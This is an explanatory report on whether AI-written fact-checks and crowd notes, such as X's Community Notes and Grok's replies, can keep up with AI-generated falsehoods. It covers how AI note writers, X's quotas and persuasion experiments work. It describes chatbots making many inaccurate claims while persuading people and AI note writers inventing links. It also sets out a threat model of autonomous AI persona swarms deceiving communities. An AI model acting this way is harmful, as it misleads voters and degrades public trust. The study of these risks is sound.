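# Can AI-written fact-checks and crowd notes keep pace with AI-generated falsehoods?

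## What are AI fact-checks and crowd notes, and what would keeping pace mean?

A fact-check is a published judgement on whether a claim is true, normally with the evidence behind it. Journalists have long written fact-checks, and since 2021 volunteers on social media have also written short corrections to other people's posts. Since 2025 AI systems have drafted corrections for people to vote on, and chatbots have answered users who ask whether a post is true. AI also makes false posts, pictures and conversations easy to produce, which raises the question of whether corrections can keep up.

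### Professional fact-checks, crowd notes and chatbot checks

In a professional fact-check, staff at a news or fact-checking organisation choose a claim, look for evidence and publish a verdict under the organisation's name. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) dates the field's rapid growth to the mid-2010s, when social media companies began to pay for it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, was the main funder. According to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checkers, organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network have examined and rated suspect posts under Meta's programme since 2016. The rating does not remove a post, but Meta then decides whether to show it to fewer people, add context to it or alert those who shared it.

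A crowd note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, that one user writes about another user's post. X's programme, Community Notes, provides the most public evidence on how such notes work. Other users rate each proposed note, and a bridging algorithm favours notes approved by people who usually disagree. X labels a note that passes Helpful and shows it to everyone beneath the post. The rest are labelled Not Helpful or, if raters reach no consensus, Needs More Ratings. X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors may also write that a post is accurate, but X has no way of showing those notes to the public (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Meta and TikTok run similar schemes.

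Some of the accounts that propose notes on X are now AI note writers, which are automated and work through a public interface. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, the developer of an early one, distinguishes between who writes a fact-check and who decides to display it. On X, AI now writes some of the notes, but people still do all the rating that determines which ones are displayed.

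Chatbot checks appear without such a vote. A user who doubts a post replies to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot built into X, usually posts an answer within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. In their own sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Unlike a crowd note, a chatbot check can also rate a post as true, as Grok did for 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a plain true or false verdict.

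### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Twitter, now X, launched its crowd notes in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, with the notes on a separate site from the posts they discussed. In early October 2022, Twitter began showing notes under posts to American users in general, the journalism institute Poynter (2022) reported. Elon Musk bought the company later that month, and Birdwatch became Community Notes in November. Getting a note approved was already hard. Volunteers wrote 787 notes in the first days after the purchase, and only 113 of them (14%) were public by 2 November.

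In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its US fact-checking partners with crowd notes, a change he presented as a return to free expression. Meta began testing the notes in March. They went public three weeks later and the US fact-checking programme closed, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

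Meanwhile, X was short of note writers, because researching and drafting a note takes effort that volunteers may not have to spare. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by a group of academics and X employees (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), proposed letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, write notes alongside people while only people rated them. X announced its interface for AI note writers on 1 July 2025, in a post quoted by The Week (2025): "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." It admitted the first AI writer on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X. By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of all Helpful notes.

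In its most recent step, on 9 September 2026, Meta began testing crowd notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. People there can sign up to contribute, but the public sees no notes during the test, and professional fact-checkers continue their work. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that once it is confident in the product, it will consider publishing notes in those countries and moving away from fact-checkers. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged it not to treat crowd notes as a direct replacement for fact-checkers, partly because the notes often rely on professional fact-checks for their evidence.

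### One false post, from publication to belief

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on election day, somebody posts an AI-generated picture of a flooded school hall on X. The caption says that every polling place in the town of Eastmere has closed and that voting will resume tomorrow. In fact, the polls are open until 8 p.m. The town, the post and its figures are all invented.

Someone first has to notice the post and doubt it. A reader can then press a button to request a note, or ask Grok about the post. Miller and colleagues explain that X uses both as signals to fill the lists of candidate posts from which AI note writers work, so a question to Grok can help start a crowd note. If a falsehood is convincing enough that nobody doubts it, X gets no signal from readers. In Eastmere, a sceptical reader asks Grok at 9.10, and Grok replies within the minute that the polls are open.

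A note takes longer because it needs research that other people can check. In this example the research is easy, because the town's election office has a web page listing every polling place as open. If the office had published nothing, a reporter could have phoned it, but an AI note writer would have needed a page to link to. In an AFP report that the Buenos Aires Times published, Phil Chetwynd, the news agency's global news director, argued more broadly that notes work only when contributors can draw on fact-checked journalism and other good sources. AFP takes part in Meta's programme and has an interest in saying so, but the Oversight Board's remark about where notes get their evidence suggests the same thing.

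The next step is drafting the note. The early AI writer had instructions from nathanpmyoung to keep the note under 280 characters, to supply the missing fact without announcing that the post is false, and to claim nothing that the linked source does not support. A note in that style would read, "Eastmere's election office lists all polling places as open until 8 p.m. today." An AI writer submits it at 9.40.

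The text of a correction is *accurate* if its statements are true and the source supports them. An accurate note can still omit what readers need to know. A note that only identified the picture as AI-generated would be correct, but would leave a reader unsure whether to go and vote.

The draft now waits for approval, and most drafts never get it. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful, including agreement between raters who usually disagree. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of an AI writer built by researchers, found that notes that became Helpful took a median of 5.9 hours when people wrote them and 7.4 hours when the AI did. Faster drafting does little to shorten this wait and may even lengthen it. Before X opened its interface, Li and colleagues warned that a flood of AI drafts could leave too few raters for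 each one. Grok's answer was there by 9.11 because it needed no approval, which also means that nobody would have stopped it if it had been wrong.

The Eastmere note reaches Helpful status at 4 p.m., and X shows it under the post. The *latency*, the time from a post's publication to a visible correction, is seven hours in this case. By 4 p.m., the post already has 300,000 of the 400,000 views it will eventually get.

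Other accounts have also posted 39 versions of the same claim with reworded captions and new pictures, and the note is attached to none of them. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) gives the handling of copies as the most likely reason why Meta has published far fewer crowd notes in the United States than it has attached fact-checking labels in the European Union. Under Meta's fact-checking programme, software finds duplicates of a debunked claim and labels them at once, whereas crowd notes need a separate vote for each copy. Mündges says each copy also needs its own note, but Meta says it can reuse an existing one. When its systems detect an identical or nearly identical post in the same app, it asks raters whether the note belongs there too, and adds it if enough of them agree. A new picture under a new caption may not count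 as nearly identical.

*Coverage* is the share of misleading posts, or of the views they receive, that carry a visible correction.

People can miss a note even after it appears. Mündges complains that notes on Meta's apps are in smaller type and partly hidden behind a "more" link. Someone who scrolled past the Eastmere post at noon has no reason to come back to it at four. Meta tries to reach some of these people by notifying users who reposted a post, commented on it or requested a note before it received one. Grok's reply has been up since morning, but it sits in the thread beneath the post. Wack and Warren cite research finding that such answers often reach only small audiences.

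Last, a reader who sees the correction has to believe it and, in this case, act on it before 8 p.m. *Effect* means the difference between what people believe or do after a correction and what they would have believed or done without it. A voter who stays at home all day and reads the note at 9 p.m. learns the truth too late to vote.

### Three ways to keep pace

Keeping pace can be measured against the number of falsehoods, the views they receive, or the beliefs they change. In the Eastmere case, these measures give very different answers. Assume that each view is a different person, that the 39 copies drew 200,000 views in total, and that one viewer in ten believes the claim without a note. Assume also that the note changes the minds of 3,000 of the 10,000 people who arrived after 4 p.m. and would otherwise have believed the claim.

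| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False posts that received a note | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Views of posts that received a note at any time | 400,000 of 600,000 | 67% |
| Views with the note already visible | 100,000 of 600,000 | 17% |
| False beliefs that the note prevented or reversed | 3,000 of 60,000 | 5% |

A platform could report any of these figures truthfully. The 67% is the most flattering, and it counts 300,000 people who saw no correction.

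Real data show a milder version of the same spread. Wack and Warren matched 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about against X's public record of notes. X displayed a note on 968 of the posts (3.3%), which received 5.3% of all likes in the sample, so the notes' coverage was somewhat better when measured by likes, a rough proxy for reach, than by number of posts. Grok gave 30,390 answers on the same 29,294 posts, about thirty for every post with a displayed note. The chatbot is far ahead at answering people who ask, but one note may put a correction in front of more of a post's viewers than thirty replies in thirty threads.

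The 3.3% figure, however, includes true posts, which should have no note, so it doesn't measure the coverage of misleading posts. Grok rated about half of the posts with a clear verdict as true. The sample also leaves out posts that had disappeared by August 2026, and some authors may have deleted theirs because of a note. Nobody has a complete list of the false posts on a platform, so every coverage figure relies on a substitute list. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* reported that the publication Indicator used posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked, and found a note on only 3% of those on Instagram. Professional fact-checkers choose different posts from those users ask a chatbot about, so the similarity between the two percentages means little.

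Whether chatbot checks and crowd notes cover the same posts also matters. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts on which users had asked the chatbot for input and found that only 11.2% had also attracted a request for a crowd note. Chatbots are therefore checking much material that few people ask volunteers to review. Counting both systems together gives higher coverage than counting either alone, provided that a chatbot's reply in a thread counts as a visible correction.

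Keeping pace also depends on how fast false posts and corrections grow. If the number of false posts grows by a factor *g* and the number of corrected ones by a factor *h*, coverage by posts changes by a factor of *h/g*. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes on X rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, with help from AI writers. If false posts had doubled in that year and each new note had gone to a different false post, coverage by posts would have fallen by 7% (1.86 ÷ 2 = 0.93). Coverage by views could still have risen if most of the additional false posts had few viewers.

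Researchers can make such calculations for X because it publishes its notes and ratings. The release that Wack and Warren used holds 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings. Meta mostly gives totals, such as the more than 200 million Americans who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges objects that this number measures how many people saw a misleading post, not how many were better informed afterwards. Results from X can be applied to Meta's apps only with caution, since both companies rely on agreement across divides but differ in how they display notes and handle copies. Meta also hasn't set its own standard for success. Mündges notes that its announcement for Latin America names no publication rate, time to display or level of coverage that would count as success, and no result that would lead the company to keep its fact-checkers.

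## How much false content does AI produce, and how well does it persuade?

AI can help people deceive others in several ways. It makes a false item easier to produce. Whoever faked the flooded school hall in Eastmere needed a sentence of instructions and no skill with photo software. AI also lets people produce more items, since rewording the caption 39 times takes minutes. It makes pictures and video realistic enough to pass as evidence, and a chatbot can argue with a doubtful voter in private, answering each objection. These changes need not occur together. A campaign can post thousands of crude items that nobody reads or one video that millions watch, and a chatbot may persuade people without leaving any public post.

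### What share of falsehoods is AI-made?

The most useful recent measurement is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Fact-checkers and university researchers collected about 3.3 million posts containing keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They then randomly sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. The sample therefore approximates what people saw, which may differ a good deal from what people uploaded. Professional fact-checkers judged which sampled posts were false or misleading, and which of those contained AI-made images or video.

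| Platform | False or misleading posts, weighted by views | AI-made share of those | AI-made falsehoods as a share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1.1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The keywords included phrases such as "climate scam" that mostly appear in false claims, so the percentages describe posts on contested topics and would be lower for a whole feed. Fact-checkers can't reliably recognise AI-written text by eye, so a false post written by a chatbot counts in the first column but not in the second. This probably lowers the figure for X more than the one for TikTok, where everything is video, but the gap between the two platforms is still wide. Most field evidence on crowd notes comes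 from X, where visible AI fakes were a small part of the false content in these four countries.

More than half of the AI-made falsehoods on TikTok and YouTube were about health. In one YouTube video, "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat, claimed that honey could raise testosterone. The video had 61,700 views and no label identifying the doctor as AI-generated, and the channel was earning money from YouTube. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-made falsehoods had a label from the platform or the creator.

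Fact-checkers' output gives some idea of the trend. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, reviewed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 or later. Since late 2025, the monthly figures have gone up and down. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted 252 articles about AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025, a share of 16%, which was then a record. The share was about 20% in January, 17% in February, 11% in May and 15% in June. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) links the June increase to a fashion for AI-made fan videos about the football World Cup. Because sporting events can affect the share, it is a poor guide to the growth of political deception. It also depends on what a limited number of journalists choose to check.

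### AI-made posts that received notes on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) used X's public record of notes to examine the 82,076 posts that had received a Helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. Based on the text of the notes, which often mention that a picture or video is synthetic, a language model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as AI-made. Human coders who compared a sample of posts in pairs largely agreed with the model's classifications.

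The AI-made posts were nearly twice as likely as the other misleading posts to be about entertainment (18.7% against 9.9%) and less likely to be about politics or health. They came from younger and smaller accounts, though these still averaged 596,000 followers, against 882,000 for the rest. The model rated 76.8% of the AI-made posts as having low believability, compared with 61.5% of the others. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the posts fooled people, because no readers rated them and the researchers had told the model that every post was misleading.

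The AI-made posts nevertheless spread further, averaging 40% more views, so they drew about a tenth of all views in the sample. After Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, format, follower numbers and other features, AI-made posts still had 16% more reposts and 12% more views. Some of this extra spread could come from the way posts enter the data, which the adjustment can't correct. A note needs raters, and a fake from a smaller account may attract enough of them only if it spreads widely, whereas a famous account's posts get scrutiny anyway.

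### Why flagged counts can be too low or too high

Suppose that AI-made posts are a share *p* of all false posts, and that an AI-made falsehood is *r* times as likely as any other to end up with a flag. The share *s* that researchers find among flagged posts is then given by

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *s* is 7.3%, as on X, the true share is about 14% when *r* is one half and about 4% when *r* is two. Nobody knows *r*, and there are reasons to think it could be above or below one.

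The most convincing fakes lower the share of noted posts identified as AI-made, because a picture that nobody doubts gets no note. AI-written text also lowers it, as do notes that explain why a claim is false without mentioning that the illustration is AI-generated. Crude fakes raise the share because a short note can easily explain why they are false, and raters who disagree about politics may still agree that a picture is synthetic. We would expect the high proportion of unbelievable posts in the X data if volunteers mostly catch the easy cases, but also if most AI fakes were simply bad.

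A count can also overstate what AI contributed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 fact-checked items with suspected AI content, 66 of them videos and 46 images. In 21 of the videos the suspicion concerned the sound, and in 26 only the footage. "AI-made" can cover anything from a wholly invented event to a real clip with a synthetic voice, and some of these lies would have circulated without AI.

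Counts of accounts are an even less direct measure of how many falsehoods AI produces. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026), but a machine-written reply can be true. On 27 August X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about American AI data centres and electricity bills, the subject X chose to publicise. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X gave no figures on reach and did not explain what the other accounts were doing.

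Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement, while X's announcement had 3.2 million views, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Although the accounts were fake, much of what they shared was genuine. Most of the posts were links, several of them to local news about a real electricity auction, and others carried AI-generated cartoons.

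Linvill's search followed a single hashtag, so we can't draw conclusions from it about the other 199,800 accounts. The number of accounts isn't a sign of AI either, because Twitter suspended a China-linked network of about the same size in August 2019, years before anyone could use a chatbot to write posts (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*).

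### How well chatbots persuade

Researchers can learn little about persuasion from flagged posts, so they have to test it on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 models, some small enough to run on a laptop.

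The most persuasive standard model, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. Someone could therefore achieve more than half of the effect by getting people to read a paragraph. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

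Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference to how persuasive the AI was. Giving the model personal information, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added an estimated 1.6 points. Instructions and further training increased persuasion more, but often made the model less accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing a subset of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

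| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy of its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | 62% accurate instead of 78%, for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, within the range of chance | +4.9 points |

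For the result in the second row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and let it choose among at least twelve drafts at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to nine, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside the safeguards of the large companies. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite show it, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service.

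The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim, true or false, and models that made more of these claims also made more mistakes. These experiments measured opinions about policy, not belief in false statements. Other experiments have tested whether a chatbot argues as well for a falsehood as for the truth.

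In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, with an effect of 15.9 points, the chatbot made 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, or six or seven errors per chat. That number alone makes fact-checking difficult. Other people also can't doubt or correct the claims as they could with a public post, because only the person the chatbot is trying to persuade sees them.

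### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear that someone will combine cheap production with conversation. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal in differing words, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. In Eastmere, a swarm might consist of a hundred invented residents who had spent months chatting about football and bin collections. On election morning, each would repeat the claim about closed polling places in its own words. Software that looks for accounts behaving alike might find nothing, and real residents might believe the claim because so many neighbours seemed to confirm it.

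Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training material. In laboratory studies, chatbots have changed people's deeply held beliefs.

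The full swarm is still a forecast, and the paper gives no example of thousands of AI personas acting on their own, testing millions of message variants or shifting a community's norms over months. It presents the harms to democracy as conditional, and more likely where platforms reward engagement and do little to verify who is behind an account.

Its main historical example is Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which human operators ran. 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which is slow and costly and can test only so many variations, and they expect AI to remove those limits. But if the campaign failed because it reached few people outside a small and possibly already sympathetic audience, a thousand more personas would not help unless they could win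 followers. The data-centre accounts that Linvill found failed to do so because X suspended each one after two or three posts. But a swarm that worked as the paper describes would be hard to detect, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

### Does the supply of falsehoods matter?

Sceptics argue that cheaper production of falsehoods changes little, because people could already find more of them than they had time to read. People also tend to choose what suits their views, and new items compete for the same attention. If the sceptics are right, deception depends mainly on who has an audience and what the platforms' ranking systems promote.

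A real picture with a false caption costs nothing to make, and research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) finds that this is still the most common kind of visual falsehood, despite the rapid rise of AI content. On X, accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods receive about ten times as many interactions per post as credible accounts with a similar following, and on YouTube about eleven times, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. YouTube also appears to share advertising money with 81% of the eligible channels that repeatedly post falsehoods. These accounts did not need AI to find an audience, but they can now use it to produce material.

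*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* records only about 2,000 views for a fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman announced his defection to Reform UK. The press still covered the video, and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in December 2025. Journalists and politicians gave it most of its publicity, which supports the sceptics' view on distribution but also means that a fake's low view count doesn't prove it had little effect.

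The TikTok figures are harder for the sceptics to dismiss. They are weighted by views, so AI-made material drew about a quarter of the views that went to falsehoods in the sample. It could still have replaced older kinds of falsehood without adding to the total. Between spring and October 2025, the share of false or misleading posts rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, while Facebook, X and Instagram stayed roughly level. TikTok and YouTube also had the most AI-made falsehood, which suggests that AI added to the total. But Science Feedback did not count AI content in the spring. On YouTube, visible AI fakes made up only 2.3 points of the October figure, so they could account for at most that much of the 3.5-point rise.

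Attention may be an even tighter limit in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot without pay. People do consult chatbots unprompted, as the 1.5 million requests to Grok and Perplexity in 2025 show, but asking for a verdict on a post takes seconds and much less effort than a nine-minute argument.

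If the sceptics are mostly right about public posts, defenders don't have to respond to every fake. They can ignore accounts that nobody reads and concentrate on the few posts that are gaining an audience, as long as they find those posts before most of the audience has moved on.

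## How does an AI system check a post and write a note?

An automated fact-checker first finds the few posts that deserve attention. It then identifies the claim in each post, searches for evidence, compares the claim with the evidence and drafts a correction. The Community Writer, the largest AI note writer on X, also discards most of its drafts before any volunteer sees them.

### From research pipelines to AI note writers

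A professional can need hours or days to check one claim, so computer scientists have long tried to automate parts of the work. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) traces the usual approach to a 2014 proposal that split fact-checking into a sequence of language-processing tasks: identifying claims, finding evidence and producing verdicts. ClaimBuster, a 2017 system described in *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), collected documents, picked out claims, matched them to existing fact-checks and looked for evidence.

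Finding evidence was the weak point of earlier systems. Some used no evidence and judged a claim by its wording. Guo and colleagues point out that this approach fails to catch well-presented falsehoods, including those written by machines. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a review that found only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included a way to find evidence. Large language models with web search have made this much easier, because one model can search, read what it finds and explain a verdict in ordinary language. The old steps remain mainly as separate instructions to a model.

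### Following one post through the steps

The Eastmere post claims that the picture shows a flooded school hall, that every polling place has closed, and that voting will resume tomorrow. A system has to pick out the claim about polling places, which matters most to voters. Some posts contain nothing to check. Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today", since nobody can collect evidence about it.

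Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT published the full instructions for the AI writer they tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The AI writer passes the post to Grok 4 Fast, which looks up who posted it and reads the top replies for signs that people are treating it as a joke. Grok then searches the web and X for sources that confirm or contradict the post. Li and Bakker instruct it to include publishers from the left, centre and right, because the finished note will need approval from people who usually disagree.

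In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building a note writer for the American elections and finding that a search can fail even when the answer is public. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials may explain an incident on Facebook or X, in posts that people can read but the bot may not be able to, so it has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat the information. If Eastmere's election office blocked bots, an AI writer couldn't read its list of open polling places. New rumours are even harder to check, because somebody has to find out what happened before a search can find the answer.

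In the MIT writer, a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, reads the post and the evidence. It can choose to write a note, mark the post as needing none, or mark the evidence as too weak, and its instructions are not to write a note when in doubt. It marked 29.0% of posts as needing no note and 6.9% as having too little evidence. Human volunteers later wrote notes that X's raters found Helpful on 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second.

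Some of that evidence probably existed, but the MIT writer couldn't find it. Of the posts it skipped for lack of evidence, volunteers wrote notes on 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content. The writer had no reverse image search or detector for synthetic pictures, which would both help with fakes like the flooded hall.

Even a confident verdict can be wrong if its sources are wrong. Guo and colleagues note that many systems never assess whether the evidence is right, so researchers often prefer to call a claim "refuted" by the evidence rather than "false".

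GPT-5-mini then writes the note using only the sources Grok found, and links to at least one of them. *GitSearch* (2026) describes a longer process, in which a model first writes a full fact-checking article and then condenses it to 280 characters.

The last step is to remove weak drafts. Models sometimes invent links or cite pages that don't support the note, so nathanpmyoung's early note writer opened each link and had Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, compare the page with the draft. The note writer also dropped drafts that answered sarcasm, that mostly agreed with the post, or that said something had not happened. The model tended to write such denials even though it had seen only a handful of search results. For rumours in August 2025 that Donald Trump had died, the instructions were to reject a draft calling them false and prefer one that said only that Trump had been seen golfing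 on 29 August, according to Reuters, which was all the source established.

### The entry test and the quota

An AI writer on X has to pass a test before volunteers see its notes. Miller and colleagues explain that X checks the writer's 50 most recently submitted notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion then scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

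The test shows that a developer can produce notes of roughly the right kind, but it doesn't check whether the notes are true. A link passes if the page opens, whatever the page contains. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, only five failed on quality (the ClaimOpinion check), 13 never submitted enough notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 accounts published notes, and 19 of those accounts are still active. Columbia Journalism Review found that raters' verdicts on each AI writer depended heavily on how the developer had designed it.

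X's developer guide also requires every note to include a source link and to label the post as misleading or not misleading. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, found that all 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 used the "misleading" label. R Street infers that the interface allows no other choice, but the guide lists both labels. The reason may instead be that X never displays notes saying that a post is accurate.

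X then sets a daily quota for each AI writer according to its *hit rate*:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) ÷ all notes counted.

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated Helpful minus the percentage rated Not Helpful. For example, if 14 of a writer's 100 counted notes are Helpful, 4 are Not Helpful and 82 are undecided, the hit rate is 10% and the writer can submit 50 notes a day. The limit is 15 notes a day at a hit rate of 5%, 200 at 15% and 500, the maximum, at 20%. According to Miller and colleagues, human writers average 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful on notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. That is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would allow an AI writer only five notes a day.

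X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. New writers start at ten notes a day, and nobody can submit more than five times their recent daily average or five notes, whichever is higher. The quota falls to five a day if raters find three of a writer's last five decided notes Not Helpful, and to two if they find eight of the last ten Not Helpful.

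The quota protects volunteers from too many poor drafts, but it also gives developers who want a large quota a reason to avoid subjects that divide raters along party lines. Even an accurate note on such a subject will probably remain undecided, and once it has ten ratings, it lowers the hit rate under both calculations.

### Where the posts come from

AI writers choose posts from four lists, which X calls feeds. In the smaller feeds, more users have signalled that the posts may be misleading. The table gives the figures for 2 to 29 June 2026, when Miller and colleagues froze the system to measure it.

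| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that appeared in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests, with a lower threshold | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as a question to Grok | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

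Beginners can use only the Small feed. To use the next two, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones in the past 90 days.

These conditions also affect speed. If the Eastmere post took the median time to appear in the Small feed, a beginner's bot would receive it at about 7 p.m., an hour before the polls close. The AI writer that submitted its note at 9.40 a.m. would almost certainly have needed the XXL feed, where a tenth of posts appear within nine minutes of publication. But most posts in that feed will never have a Helpful note, so a writer that drafted notes on all of them would soon lose its quota.

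### Inside the Community Writer

The Community Writer deals with this by predicting, at nearly every stage, what raters will approve. Its first component, the Notable Post Model, is a small neural network trained on earlier posts from the feeds. It estimates whether a post will receive a Helpful note from anyone, based on the post's views, likes, reposts, age and language, a numerical summary of its text, and the author's followers and history of notes.

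The prediction differs from a judgement that a post is false. Because posts with few viewers rarely attract the ten ratings a note needs, the model learns to skip them even when a correction would be easy. This fits the sceptics' advice to ignore falsehoods that nobody reads, as long as the model can distinguish posts with no audience from those that haven't found one yet. If the Community Writer first handles a post within 45 minutes of publication, it therefore gives the post another chance 45 minutes later, when more people may have reacted to it. If a backlog builds up, the system starts with the queues that have the most user demand and the best predicted chances, and takes the newest posts in each queue first.

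Two models then research the post separately. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions. CN Grok, a version of Grok that X trained further on notes people had found helpful, works from shorter instructions that include sources suggested by users who requested a note. Both can search the web, open pages and look at pictures, videos and profiles on X. Either can decline to write if the post needs no correction or there is no adequate source for a note. Otherwise each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each model.

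The surviving drafts go through filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The *Helpfulness Rejector*, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. It is more lenient when more users have asked for a note.
- The *Recent Context Rejector* compares the draft with the Community Writer's last 100 Helpful notes and the last 100 that raters disliked, and blocks drafts that repeat a specific earlier mistake.
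- The *Screenshot Rejector* examines images of the post and of the linked pages. If a note says that a picture comes from an older event, the linked page has to show exactly that picture.

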